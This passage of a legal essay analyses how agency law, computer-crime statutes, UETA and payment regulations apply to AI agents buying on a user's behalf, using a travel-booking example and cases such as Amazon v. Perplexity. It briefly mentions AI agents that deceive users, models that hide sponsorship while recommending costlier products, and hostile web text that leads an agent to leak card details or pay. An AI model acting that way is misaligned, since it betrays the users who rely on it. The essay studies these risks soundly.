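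That settles what the principal and the agent owe each other, but the carrier also has a claim. If the principal did something that made the agent's authority look unlimited, such as opening an account with the carrier in the agent's name, she owes the carrier the full $150 and can recover $50 from the agent. Otherwise, the contract does not bind her, and the carrier can claim its loss from the agent under section 6.10, which treats anyone who makes a contract for another person as guaranteeing that he has the power to do so. The principal may still have to pay something for the delivery, because she benefited from it.

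The $50 figure assumes that the agent would otherwise have spent the whole $100. If the agent would instead have used the $95 courier, the principal is $55 worse off. If no carrier could meet the deadline for less than $100, her two instructions conflict. The agent should then call her, and if she doesn't answer, the reasonable choice may depend on whether the envelope contains a business bid or a birthday card.

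The non-refundable fare costs $700 and the refundable one $760. If the nephew knows of no reason why his aunt might cancel, he probably has authority to buy the cheaper ticket. Its conditions are significant, but they are part of the purchase she asked for. Her budget also suggests that she cares about price. In that case, the airline can keep her money if she falls ill, and her nephew owes her nothing.

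The result changes if he had already read that his aunt's mother was ill. A reasonable person would then have asked his aunt before giving up the right to a refund, so he probably lacked actual authority. If she had told the airline that he would be booking for her, he had apparent authority and the purchase still binds her, because the airline knew nothing about her mother. If she cancels, she can claim $700 from him, because she loses that amount and would have got a full refund on a refundable ticket. If she flies, she has no loss to claim, because his breach saved her $60. Without apparent authority, the airline would have to return her money and could pursue him for its own loss.

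The nephew almost certainly has no actual authority to cancel the medical appointment, because his aunt did not mention it and booking a holiday did not require it. The cancellation also has serious consequences separate from the purchase of a holiday, although comment h is about legal consequences and the worst ones here are medical.

Whether the cancellation binds her depends on what she led the clinic to believe. If she had told the clinic that her nephew managed her appointments, it could give away the slot and charge any cancellation fee in its terms. If she had neither told it this nor carelessly misled it, then in law she never cancelled, but that may not help her much once another patient has taken the slot. In either case, the nephew has breached his duty to her and must compensate her for the loss he caused. A fee or the price of a private appointment is easy to calculate. If the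 delay worsens her illness, she would have to prove that an earlier appointment would have prevented the decline, and her nephew may not be able to pay.

### Broad words and specific ones

Mrs Duncan's power of attorney was worded very broadly, but the Kentucky court held that it did not cover an arbitration agreement. A line naming arbitration would probably have been enough. The traveller's instruction works in much the same way. Adding "do whatever it takes" would give her nephew more freedom over flights and hotels, where he already had plenty, but it would not safely authorise him to move her clinic appointment. He could do that if she added "you can move my clinic appointment to June".

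For most of the task, she does not need to foresee the nephew's choices, because his authority extends to whatever he reasonably understands her to want when he acts. For acts with serious consequences outside the task, she must have considered the act itself, or at least that kind of act, and told him so. Many cases will fall between the two, and the doctrine depends on the nephew to notice them and ask. He has good reason to ask, since he may be liable if he guesses wrong.

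## Whether agency law can apply to software

The nephew had authority to act for his aunt because he agreed to do so. When a traveller gives an AI agent the same instruction, it is unclear whether anyone has agreed to act for her. Agency also requires two persons, and section 1.04 of the Restatement limits "persons" to individuals, organisations, governments and other entities that can hold rights and incur obligations. Under a comment on that section, which Kolt quotes, a computer program can be neither a principal nor a legal agent, and is "at present" an instrument of the people who use it.

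Kolt calls this the apparent consensus but notes that "at present" leaves room for a different rule. The drafters also cited only one article in support and did not mention earlier work on the other side. Deborah DeMott, the law professor who served as the Restatement's Reporter, compared such software in 2006 to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine. Kolt considers such descriptions outdated because AI agents can already deceive people and withhold information. Better software weakens the comparison with a fax machine more than it weakens the definition, because a program that can mislead its user still cannot own property or owe a debt.

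If an AI agent is only an instrument, it has no authority to exceed, and anything it buys is the traveller's own purchase. She would need some other rule, such as the law on mistakes in contracts, to escape a purchase that no reasonable person would have thought she wanted.

### The case for treating software as a legal agent

Samir Chopra and Laurence White argue that the law could treat software as a legal agent when it makes contracts. Kolt describes their book, *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), as the most comprehensive treatment of the subject. Chopra and White suggest the term "constructive agent", where "constructive" has its legal sense: courts treat something as if it met a definition that it does not strictly meet.

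An agency analysis helps with contracts that no human has considered. If an AI agent accepts a fare while the traveller is asleep, she has not agreed to the terms herself, but under that analysis the contract binds her if she authorised purchases of that kind or led the airline to believe that she had.

John Fischer argued in 1997 that if someone uses a computer as she would use a human legal agent, the law should treat the two alike. Matthew Scherer points out that agency law already expects legal agents to use discretion and sometimes to disobey, so unpredictable software doesn't present it with a new problem. But Anthony Bellia wrote in 2001 that giving bots actual authority would create a relationship nobody could recognise as agency. Shawn Bayern (2021) thinks agency law needlessly complicates the legal response when an algorithm does something unexpected.

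Scholars also disagree about whether agency law suits software better or worse as it becomes more autonomous. Kolt, citing Chopra and White, suggests that agency might be a matter of degree, with a stronger case for applying it to more autonomous systems. Simon Chesterman (2021) argues that agency law stops being useful when AI becomes fast, autonomous and opaque. When a legal agent acts beyond her authority, she is generally liable instead of the principal.

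Both arguments have some merit because they concern different rules. As software makes more choices, there is more reason to ask which ones the user authorised. But greater independence also lets software do more things she did not authorise, and the software cannot pay for any harm that results.

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin avoid the question of legal status in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). As Kolt summarises their argument, courts can ascribe intentions to AI and apply objective standards, so liability does not depend on whether a program has intentions of its own. If an AI agent cancels a clinic appointment, a court could ask whether the people who deployed it took reasonable care. This is a sensible way to decide who pays for harm, but it is less useful for deciding whether a contract binds the traveller, because a company can take every reasonable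 precaution and still sell software that buys a ticket she did not authorise.

### Borrowing from agency law

Kolt uses agency law and economists' work on delegation to identify what can go wrong with AI agents, but does not ask courts to treat them as legal agents. The software may have information that the user lacks, it must use discretion, and it may serve someone else's interests. People manage these problems with human delegates through incentives, monitoring and enforcement, but Kolt argues that these may fail with AI agents.

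A company can tie a manager's pay to its profits, but money does not by default motivate an AI agent. The philosopher Matthew Oliver observes that programming it to care about its own resources would create the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to solve. Many of its failures are also failures of competence, such as misreading a fare table, which a bonus would not fix. Monitoring is difficult because the software can act faster than a person can follow. Other AI agents could monitor it, but they are vulnerable to the same faults. A user can usually switch an AI agent off, much as a principal can revoke authority, but fines, prison and disgrace do not deter it.

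Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, agree that equating software with human legal agents is a mistake. They treat agency law as a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet, and look for ways to engineer software that could satisfy it. In an example they take from Russell and Norvig's textbook, a chess program whose only goal is to win might distract its opponent and make an illegal move if it can act beyond the board.

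Developers try to close such gaps between a goal and the wishes behind it through value alignment, which means training AI in human values. Desai and Riedl compared this training with implied authority in an earlier paper, but they find that computer science's theory of agents has no equivalent of the duty of loyalty, which they want developers to include in alignment. The theory also neglects third parties. Under agency law, it matters whether a seller knows that a buyer is acting for someone else, and for whom, because the seller needs to judge who will pay.

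Desai and Riedl think that existing online commerce can largely fill the gap on third parties. Card companies and marketplaces protect buyers and sellers. Programs also communicate through application programming interfaces (APIs), which specify what one program must send to get a response from another. An API could require an AI agent to identify its user and state the limits of its authority, and software would have less opportunity than a human to ignore the requirement.

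This is persuasive for payments, but less so for the rest of the holiday. An API can reject an order that exceeds a stated budget, but it cannot detect that the traveller didn't want the non-refundable ticket in a correctly formatted order. The API also doesn't help when an AI agent clicks and types through a clinic's website like an ordinary visitor.

Cheong, Hua and colleagues are more pessimistic. In *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, they argue that the relationship between user and software is too ill-defined for agency law, that AI agents cannot fulfil a legal agent's duties, and that the usual ways of enforcing those duties do not work on software. They seem to contradict Desai and Riedl on the duty to keep the principal informed. Desai and Riedl think developers can make software report to its user with little room to disobey, but Cheong and colleagues cite research showing that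 language models are often overconfident and that the reasoning they write out may not be how they reached an answer. Even the cost of running an AI agent is hard to predict, because the amount of text a model processes can vary up to thirtyfold between runs of the same coding task.

These positions are compatible if they concern different kinds of report. Ordinary software can reliably log every booking and message, so the log would show that an AI agent bought a $700 ticket. The model's explanation of why it chose that ticket is much weaker evidence.

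### Which rules survive without a human

Section 2.02 of the Restatement, the rule on interpreting instructions, determines what a legal agent has authority to do. Separate rules determine who is liable when he exceeds that authority or does the job badly. Most differences between software and people undermine these liability rules more than they undermine section 2.02.

Assent determines whether an agency relationship exists and whether the legal agent owes any duties. It matters less for interpreting instructions. A stranger who found the traveller's instruction on a piece of paper could work out what it covered without agreeing to carry it out.

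Under a comment that Desai and Riedl quote, a legal agent has no authority for an act if he did not believe the principal had authorised it, even if that belief would have been reasonable. Kolt notes that determining what an AI agent believes is difficult and controversial. A court could drop the belief requirement and ask only what a reasonable reader with the same information would have concluded. Without assent, then, the software owes no duties, but most of the rule on interpreting instructions can still apply.

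Software has no assets, which is a problem for liability. Suppose an AI agent makes the same mistake as the nephew. It buys the $700 non-refundable fare despite having read that the traveller's mother is ill, and the traveller later cancels. The table shows who bears the loss, leaving aside claims about mistakes or defective products. The "provider" is the company that supplies her AI agent.

| How the law treats the purchase | If the traveller had led the airline to believe it was authorised | If she had not |
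|---|---|---|
| The software is her tool | She loses $700 | She loses $700 |
| The software is her legal agent | She loses $700 and has no one to claim it from | The airline returns $700 and has no one to pursue for its own loss |
| The provider is her legal agent | She loses $700 but can claim it from the provider | The airline returns $700 and can pursue the provider for its own loss |

Treating the software as the legal agent can protect the traveller only by leaving the airline with the loss. The rule on reading instructions still determines whether the purchase was authorised, but the nephew's reason to ask when in doubt is gone. An AI agent will ask only if its developer designed it to, and developers have more reason to do so if they may be liable.

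The absence of a fiduciary duty affects how to read an instruction. According to a comment in the Restatement, which Kolt quotes, principals without this protection would need to give more elaborate and specific instructions to close gaps that a legal agent might exploit for himself. One sentence is enough for the nephew because he must interpret it in his aunt's interest. If no one owes the traveller loyalty, "under $3,000" might seem to permit a $2,990 package that earns the provider a commission, even when an equally good one costs $2,600.

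A court could still apply the rule on reading instructions by assuming that the software reads her instruction as a loyal assistant would, whether or not it is loyal. Training AI agents to be loyal, as Desai and Riedl propose, may make the $2,990 booking less likely, but it does not give her a claim to the commission. She has that claim only if a person or company owes her a duty of loyalty.

Several parties also control an AI agent at once. Cheong and colleagues list the company that trains the model, the company that hosts it, the developer that builds a product around it, and the user. Outsiders can influence the agent too, by hiding instructions in a web page it reads. Cheong and colleagues conclude that it is often impossible to say who the principal is.

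This is less of a problem in deciding what the traveller authorised. A developer's hidden instruction to favour partner hotels did not come from her, and neither did text on a booking site, so neither can add to her authorisation. If the software follows either one beyond what she authorised, it has exceeded its authority.

Deciding who is liable is much harder when several companies shaped the software. If it chose a bad hotel, the cause might be its training, the developer's instructions or a faulty search tool. Cheong and colleagues point out that without internal records, careless testing and a deliberate trade-off can look the same from outside.

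Human delegation can also involve organisations and subagents. Cheong and colleagues acknowledge that the law handles this by treating each link as a separate pair of principal and legal agent. Courts could similarly pair the traveller with the company that sold her the product, and leave that company to recover from its suppliers. The relationship would then be better defined than Cheong and colleagues suggest, although she would still have no contract with most of the other companies.

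Finally, a nephew who misreads his aunt's instruction harms only her, but companies can copy software, so the same trained system can serve millions of people. Suppose it makes 100,000 bookings and wrongly gives up the right to a $700 refund in 1% of them. Those 1,000 travellers could lose up to $700,000 in total, but few of them would go to court over one ticket.

Copying the software does not change what any of these travellers authorised, since section 2.02 still requires a court to consider each person's words and circumstances. But it makes individual lawsuits a poor way to correct the software. It also strengthens the case for holding the provider responsible, because a company that has received hundreds of similar complaints can foresee the next one and may be able to prevent it with a single update.

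Copying can also create conflicts of interest. Kolt imagines one customer's AI agent negotiating a price with another's, when the same company developed and operates both. A human agent can handle such a conflict by getting every principal's consent, but Kolt considers this highly impractical for a system with thousands or millions of principals.

### Duties for the provider

A provider can own assets, make promises and owe duties, so several of these objections do not apply to it. Proposals to give technology companies such duties predate current AI agents. In 2015 Jack Balkin proposed treating companies that hold large amounts of personal data as "information fiduciaries", and Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog later argued for a broader duty of loyalty. According to Cheong and colleagues, these duties fitted online platforms awkwardly because platforms serve many users with conflicting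 interests and seldom carry out tasks for them. AI agents are a better fit because their users give them tasks.

In the holiday example, a provider's duty of loyalty could prohibit it from taking a secret commission from a hotel, representing the hotel in the same deal, or using the traveller's passport data to train a new model. The Restatement imposes corresponding duties on human legal agents. Cheong and colleagues cite a test by Wu and colleagues (2026) of 23 language models giving commercial recommendations, in which most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. The models also concealed the sponsorship. A traveller who only receives advice can look for a better offer before paying, but an AI agent that can buy for her may have done so before she looks.

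The main legal obstacle is again assent, since a provider can reply that it only supplied a tool. Desai and Riedl expect providers to disclaim perfect operation in their terms of service, as software companies already do. Legislation could impose duties regardless of those terms. Cheong and colleagues point to the US Investment Advisers Act of 1940, which places fiduciary and disclosure duties on advisory firms, and to a California law that forbids talent agencies from sharing fees with employers.

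The burden of proof could also change. Kolt suggests a rebuttable presumption of disloyalty, under which AI agents would have to justify their actions in terms of the user's interests. If that duty fell on the provider, the provider would have to explain why the $2,990 package was better for the traveller than the $2,600 one.

Some scholars would instead make providers liable as employers are for wrongs their employees commit at work. Cheong and colleagues think this doctrine fits software badly because it depends on whether the employee was acting within the scope of employment. Courts may treat drunkenness as within that scope for a sailor but not for a truck driver, and software does not get drunk or pursue private motives. They object more to this legal test than to making providers pay. They support placing liability on whoever can best manage the risk, and they suggest strict liability,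 which does not require proof of fault, for some kinds of harm.

A duty of care also needs a standard. Human professions have licensing exams, codes of conduct and decades of malpractice cases, but Cheong and colleagues find nothing comparable for AI agents. Benchmarks rank models but don't define acceptable conduct. A court could start by asking what a competent human travel agent would have done. Such a person would not cancel a client's medical appointment without asking, so a provider whose software did so would have to explain why a lower standard should apply.

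Loyalty to the user also needs limits. Cheong and colleagues warn that an AI agent with undivided loyalty might ignore its provider's safeguards to serve the user. Agency law already provides part of the answer, since a legal agent need not obey unlawful instructions. A provider is not being disloyal when it stops its software from paying with a stolen card, but it probably is when it stops the software from claiming a refund from a partner airline, even if it calls both restrictions safety measures.

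Kolt would have AI agents promote a wider range of interests than the user's own. Desai and Riedl reply that this gives no guidance when those interests conflict, unless someone decides whose come first. A duty owed to the traveller is narrower but easier for a court to apply. Harm to others, such as the friend whose passport is in her folder, would need separate rules.

Until the law changes, Cheong and colleagues want developers to tell users plainly that an AI agent is not a fiduciary, much as financial advisers disclose whether they are. The notice would correct a false impression, but it would not protect anyone from a secret commission. A traveller who took it seriously would have to list every fare, commission and use of her data that she does not accept, and fiduciary duties are meant to make such long instructions unnecessary.

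## What courts, statutes and payment rules have decided

While scholars debate new duties for providers, courts are deciding disputes about AI agents under older laws, written with hackers, automated ordering systems and stolen bank cards in mind. An AI agent can therefore access a website lawfully on a user's behalf and still leave her with an unexpected bill.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

In 2025, the AI start-up Perplexity released Comet, a web browser that runs on the user's own computer and includes an optional AI agent called the Assistant. According to the opinion of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (Smith, 2026), the Assistant finds a product on Amazon by taking screenshots of the browser window and sending them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. It can also log in to a customer's account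 and place orders, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

Before the release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to use Amazon's store, and it repeated this afterwards. Browsers normally identify themselves to websites with a short text, the user-agent string. Perplexity chose not to use a string that would have revealed an active AI agent and allowed Amazon to block it. The companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly altered the string after Amazon blocked the Assistant.

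In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian statute. For the federal claim, Amazon had to show that Perplexity had intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, or exceeded its authorisation, and obtained information that way. It also had to show at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

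In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney indicated that the dispute was a close call but granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, which applies while the case continues. MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon* quotes her finding of strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". On this reasoning, a customer's permission was not enough if Amazon refused its own. The hours Amazon's employees spent building tools to block Comet counted towards the $5,000. Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Wins Preliminary Injunction Against Perplexity’s Comet* reports that the order also required Perplexity to destroy any Amazon data it collected through Comet. But Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) explains that the Ninth Circuit paused the order during the appeal.

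*When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service?* criticises Chesney for not considering whether an AI agent is more like a browser or a human assistant using delegated credentials. The difference matters because a customer using a browser is making the visit herself, whereas an assistant is a second visitor who might need Amazon's permission.

### Why the Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction

On appeal, Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a shopper's address and card number at checkout. Perplexity argued that none of its computers had connected to Amazon's servers and that the Assistant had no intentions apart from the user's directions. Amazon replied that the Assistant chose its own steps and that Perplexity's servers directed it, so the Assistant's actions were Perplexity's.

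Both companies relied on earlier cases about Facebook. In one, from 2016, the Ninth Circuit held Power Ventures liable for sending promotional messages through Facebook after Facebook told it to stop, even though Facebook's users had agreed to share the promotion. But the court assumed, without discussion, that Power Ventures had accessed Facebook's computers. In the other, a trial court declined to hold BrandTotal liable for a browser extension that passively recorded what Facebook sent to users. Judge Smith found neither case a perfect match, since the Assistant appears to do more than collect data passively.

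On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled for Perplexity. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and the court held that this means a person or an organisation. The Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". On the evidence so far, the court concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had entered Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help. Receiving screenshots and sending back instructions did not by themselves amount to entry. The Californian claim was likely to fail for the same reason, even if that statute defines access more broadly.

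The court also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favor. If Perplexity had committed a crime by entering a customer's account, the customer might have committed one too by helping it. The court doubted that Congress had meant to expose shoppers to prosecution for using an AI browser.

Amazon's evidence of harm did not persuade the court either. Amazon had argued that the Assistant might not choose the best price, delivery method or product, which could damage Amazon's reputation with customers. The court found this harm too abstract to favour an injunction. It also found the evidence of security risks limited, because Amazon's expert had described only one risk that involved a shopping website, and that site was not Amazon's.

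Amazon then asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless" (Konnath, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*, 2026). The court rejected the request on 10 September, leaving the August ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports the allegation that Perplexity's own servers contradicted what it had told the judges. Perplexity asked the trial court to dismiss the new complaint. At a hearing in November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's employees, might be viable, according to *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026). In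 the latest ruling, reported on 1 December in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026), the judge removed parts of the complaint but allowed Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed, though Amazon must still prove them.

### What the ruling leaves open

The decision concerns a preliminary injunction and one element of two computer-crime statutes. Judge Smith left open whether different evidence could show that Perplexity controls the Assistant so closely that Perplexity itself enters Amazon's servers. The National Law Review lists facts that could change the result, including a provider whose own servers connect to the website, a provider that holds the user's credentials, and an AI agent that acts without a specific instruction. A traveller who types the same sentence into two products could therefore be the person accessing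 the airline's site with one but not the other.

The court did not decide whether a user is bound by a purchase she did not intend. Nobody had asked it to, because Amazon objected only to the Assistant's presence in its store and no customer was contesting a purchase. The court also left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what the Assistant does.

The court's description of the Assistant as a tool does not establish that the traveller herself has bought a $700 non-refundable ticket when the Assistant buys one. The court was interpreting the word "whoever" in a criminal statute, and it limited its holding to access. Entering a shop is also a different act from agreeing to buy something there. The ruling gives the traveller a good argument that she may bring the software with her to a site, but whether she has bought the ticket is a question of contract law.

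### Whose permission counts

Perplexity presents the case as one about users' rights. A spokesperson promised, in a statement quoted by The Indian Express, that the company would keep fighting for people's right to choose whatever AI they want. Perplexity also claimed that Amazon objects to AI agents because they don't see its advertising. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation that supported Perplexity's position on the statutes, objects to penalising tools that automate people's access to their own information. EFF, a digital rights group that also filed a brief, thinks the court was right, legally and technically, that users operate the tool.

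The argument for a right to delegate is strongest where the customer could have done everything herself through her own account. If she may shop on Amazon with a browser that fills in her address, it isn't obvious why she needs Amazon's approval to use one that also compares prices.

Amazon's reply is that it owns the store, and in September it blocked Muse, an AI agent from Meta, with a notice that unauthorised AI agents breach the conditions its customers have accepted. Constantin reports that Amazon thinks an application that buys from other businesses should operate openly and respect those businesses' decisions about whether to take part. Amazon compares this to the arrangement between online travel agencies and airlines. It also complains that Muse does not identify itself, appears to store customers' credentials and bypasses the personalised parts of the store. Meta had already said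 that Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods, because it uses them from secure storage.

The travel agency comparison helps Amazon less than it may seem to. A travel agency has many customers and its own commercial relationship with the airline. That describes Meta and Perplexity fairly well if they are the ones shopping, but the Ninth Circuit held that, on the evidence before it, the user was the one shopping.

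Whether AI agents must identify themselves is the more difficult issue. A shop has legitimate reasons to want disclosure, such as detecting fraud. Without it, a platform cannot distinguish a customer's AI agent from an intruder using a stolen password. But a shop that can recognise every AI agent can also refuse every one, so a rule that required disclosure without limiting refusal would let each platform veto how its customers delegate.

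In comments added to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), the law professor Eric Goldman sees merit on both sides. He writes that Amazon had made its wishes very clear and that website operators need a power to exclude in order to repel attacks, but he expects them to claim more of that power than they need. If operators rely on their terms of service instead, he warns, ordinary people may face legal risk on every site whose rules they have not checked.

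The Ninth Circuit held only that two statutes probably do not prohibit what Perplexity did. It did not recognise a general right to delegate, and a footnote preserves Amazon's ability to regulate access through its terms with users. Under this ruling, a customer who sends an AI agent to a store that bans them is therefore unlikely to be liable for hacking, but she may be in breach of contract. The traveller would be in the same position with an airline that bans AI agents in terms she has accepted. Goldman asks whether Amazon could sue Perplexity's users if Perplexity itself is not responsible.

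### Contracts that no human reviewed

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) is a model statute from 1999 that almost every American state has adopted. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action, or to respond to messages, without review by an individual. The term does not refer to an agent in the legal sense, and it covers a website's ordering system as well as an AI agent.

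Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if no individual was aware of their actions or reviewed the resulting terms. So the traveller cannot get out of a ticket purchase merely because she was asleep when her AI agent dealt with the airline's booking system. Section 14 leaves the content of the contract to ordinary law, so it does not settle whether an arbitration clause in the booking terms is enforceable.

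Whether the contract is hers depends on section 9, which attributes an electronic record to a person if it was her act. She or the airline can prove this by any means, including evidence about the security procedure. The official comments treat an electronic agent as a tool whose actions count as those of the person using it. That person is generally responsible for the results, because a tool has no will of its own. The drafters realised that programs might one day act autonomously and expected courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent.

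This favours the airline, but some doubt remains. The drafters were thinking of programs that follow preset instructions, such as one that reorders stock when a shelf is nearly empty. The owner of that program has chosen the product, quantity and supplier in advance, whereas the traveller has chosen a budget. It is also unclear whether she or the company that runs the AI agent is the one "using" it. The federal E-SIGN Act does not settle the issue, because it upholds contracts made through electronic agents only where their action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

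UETA's rule for mistakes is a poor fit for this booking. Under section 10, an individual who makes an error while dealing with another person's electronic agent can undo the transaction only if that agent gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error. She must also report it promptly, return what she received and not have benefited from it. The rule would help a traveller who types "11" for "1" on a website with no confirmation page. When her own AI agent chooses the wrong fare, she has made no typing error, and the airline's site probably displayed a confirmation page, which the AI agent clicked through. She would have to rely on the general law of mistake.

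The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) dealt with surprising results more directly in its Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), which has no force in a country until that country enacts it. Under the model law, the parties can agree on a procedure for attributing an automated action. Without an agreement, the action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose.

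A separate provision covers unexpected actions. The other party may not rely on an action if the person to whom it is attributed could not reasonably have expected it, and the other party knew or ought to have known that she did not expect it. If an AI agent bought forty seats on one flight in a traveller's name, the airline could not hold her to the purchase, because she could not have expected it and the airline should have noticed. The provision would not cover one non-refundable seat, even if the purchase astonished her, because the airline sells thousands of them and would have no reason to suspect that she did not expect it. The provision therefore gives her little protection against a plausible choice that she would have refused.

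### Whose knowledge, and whose words

The law of mistake often depends on what one party knew about the other's error, which is hard to apply if both parties were programs. The Singapore Court of Appeal considered this problem in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). B2C2 used a program to trade cryptocurrency on an exchange that Quoine ran. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine cut its pricing program off from outside market data, and the exchange ran short of normal orders. B2C2's program then used a fallback price that its programmer had set for a market with too few orders, and sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the going rate.

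Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the buyers had traded under a mistake. For one form of this defence, it had to show that B2C2 knew of the mistake. The majority held that this depended on what the programmer knew from when he wrote the program up to the trades. He had neither known that anyone would trade by mistake nor designed the program to profit from it, so the defence failed. The majority also thought the buyers had been wrong about how the exchange would operate, not about the terms of their trades. Jonathan Mance dissented. He thought the court should consider what an honest and reasonable trader would have concluded on learning of the trades, and that such a trader would have known at once that something had gone badly wrong.

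The majority relied on the program being deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output. Its programmer could therefore be said to have decided in advance what it would do, but nobody decides in advance which fare a language model will choose. Suppose an airline offers a $700 ticket for $7 by mistake, and a traveller's AI agent buys it while she is asleep. She doesn't know the price, and the engineers who trained the model have never thought about that flight. If a court considers only what these people knew, it will find that nobody knew of the mistake, even if the agent wrote in its log that the price was probably an error. Mance's test works better here because it depends on how the trade would look to a reasonable person.

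*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) concerned a company's responsibility for its own software. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. Another page of the website said the airline did not give the reduction after travel, and Air Canada refused his claim. The airline argued before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that it was not liable for information from the chatbot. The tribunal took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the submission remarkable.

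The tribunal held Air Canada responsible for everything on its website and found that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It saw no reason why a customer should check one part of the site against another. Moffatt received C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The tribunal's decisions do not bind courts, but this one makes it harder for a business to blame its software.

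In *Moffatt*, Air Canada was liable for its own carelessness in running a service that it could test and correct. The traveller can do little to test or correct her AI agent, so the case is weaker support for a seller who argues that she too must answer for software she has put to work. The company that supplies the agent is closer to Air Canada's position, and the traveller might cite the case against that company if it wrongly assured her that a fare was refundable.

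### When a payment counts as authorised

If the traveller asks her bank to reverse the payment for the non-refundable fare, the bank will apply a different set of rules, which Congress and regulators designed mainly to protect people whose cards had been lost or stolen. A bank seldom knows what a customer told the person using her card, so these rules depend heavily on how that person got the card.

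Regulation E covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from a consumer's account. Section 1005.2(m) defines an unauthorised transfer as one that a person other than the consumer initiates without actual authority, and from which the consumer receives no benefit. The definition excludes transfers by anyone to whom she "furnished" the access device, such as a card or code, until she tells her bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorised. Without this exclusion, the traveller could argue about what her instruction covered. According to the official interpretation, a consumer who gives a relative her card is fully liable even if the relative exceeds the authority she gave.

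Regulation Z covers credit cards. Under section 1026.12(b), use is unauthorised if the user has no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder receives no benefit. The cardholder then owes at most $50. If she gave someone the card and some authority to use it, the official interpretation makes her liable even for charges that exceed that authority, until she notifies the card issuer that the person may no longer use the card.

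Neither regulation mentions AI agents. The traveller will struggle to call the payment unauthorised, because either the software is her tool and she made the payment herself, or the company that runs it made the payment with card details she gave it. Telling the AI agent to stop buying things is not enough, because these provisions require her to notify the bank or card issuer.

The result could differ if a criminal is involved. Both official interpretations treat a payment as unauthorised if the person making it got the card or access device through fraud or robbery. This should protect the traveller if hostile text on a website causes her AI agent to reveal her card number and a thief then uses it. The outcome is much less clear if the text causes the agent to make the payment, because the thief never obtains the card or its number.

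### The non-refundable fare by debit and by credit

Suppose the traveller saved her card details in the AI agent's settings, and the agent buys the $700 non-refundable ticket to save $60. She would have refused that ticket if asked. She then falls ill and cannot fly.

If she used a debit card, the $700 has left her bank account, and Regulation E does not require the bank to refund her if she reports the transfer as unauthorised. The bank can reply that she gave the agent her card details and had not told the bank to refuse its payments. It need not investigate what she meant by "under $3,000". The ticket may also count as a benefit to her, although she never used it.

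If she paid by credit card, she can withhold the disputed amount while the issuer investigates. But the AI agent had at least some authority to use the card, and exceeding that authority does not make the use unauthorised. Regulation Z also lets a cardholder raise some claims against a seller as a defence against the card issuer. She must first try in good faith to settle with the seller, the purchase must exceed $50, and it must ordinarily have taken place in her home state or within 100 miles of her address. However, if the airline described the fare accurately and the contract binds her, she has no claim against the airline to raise.

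A payment can therefore be "authorised" because she handed over her credentials, whatever she consented to buy. This meaning is convenient for banks, which process millions of payments and cannot read each customer's instructions, but it is a bad guide to anything else. The nephew in the earlier example, who knew that his aunt's mother was ill, probably lacked actual authority to buy the non-refundable ticket. His aunt could claim her loss from him, but her bank could still treat his payment as authorised. Similarly, a bank's refusal to refund the traveller does not prove that she agreed to the fare, that the airline may keep the money or that the AI agent's provider owes her nothing.

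### Business payments and a British comparison

Businesses that move money by wire transfer have less protection. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which American states have enacted, governs orders such as an employer's instruction to its bank to pay a travel company. Under section 4A-202, an order is authorised if the customer authorised it or is bound by it under the law of agency. An order that fails this test can still count as the customer's if the bank and the customer agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank proves that it followed the procedure and acted in good faith.

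Suppose an employer gives its AI agent the codes for its bank's security procedure, and the agent orders a payment of $30,000 for a staff trip that cost $3,000. The bank can probably charge the employer's account because the codes are correct. Under Section 4A-203, the employer can avoid the charge if it proves that the order was not caused, directly or indirectly, by a person it had entrusted with payments or by someone who got access through a source it controlled. A lawyer could try to argue that this exception applies because software is not a person. But an employee presumably set up the agent and gave it the codes, so a person seems to have caused the order indirectly.

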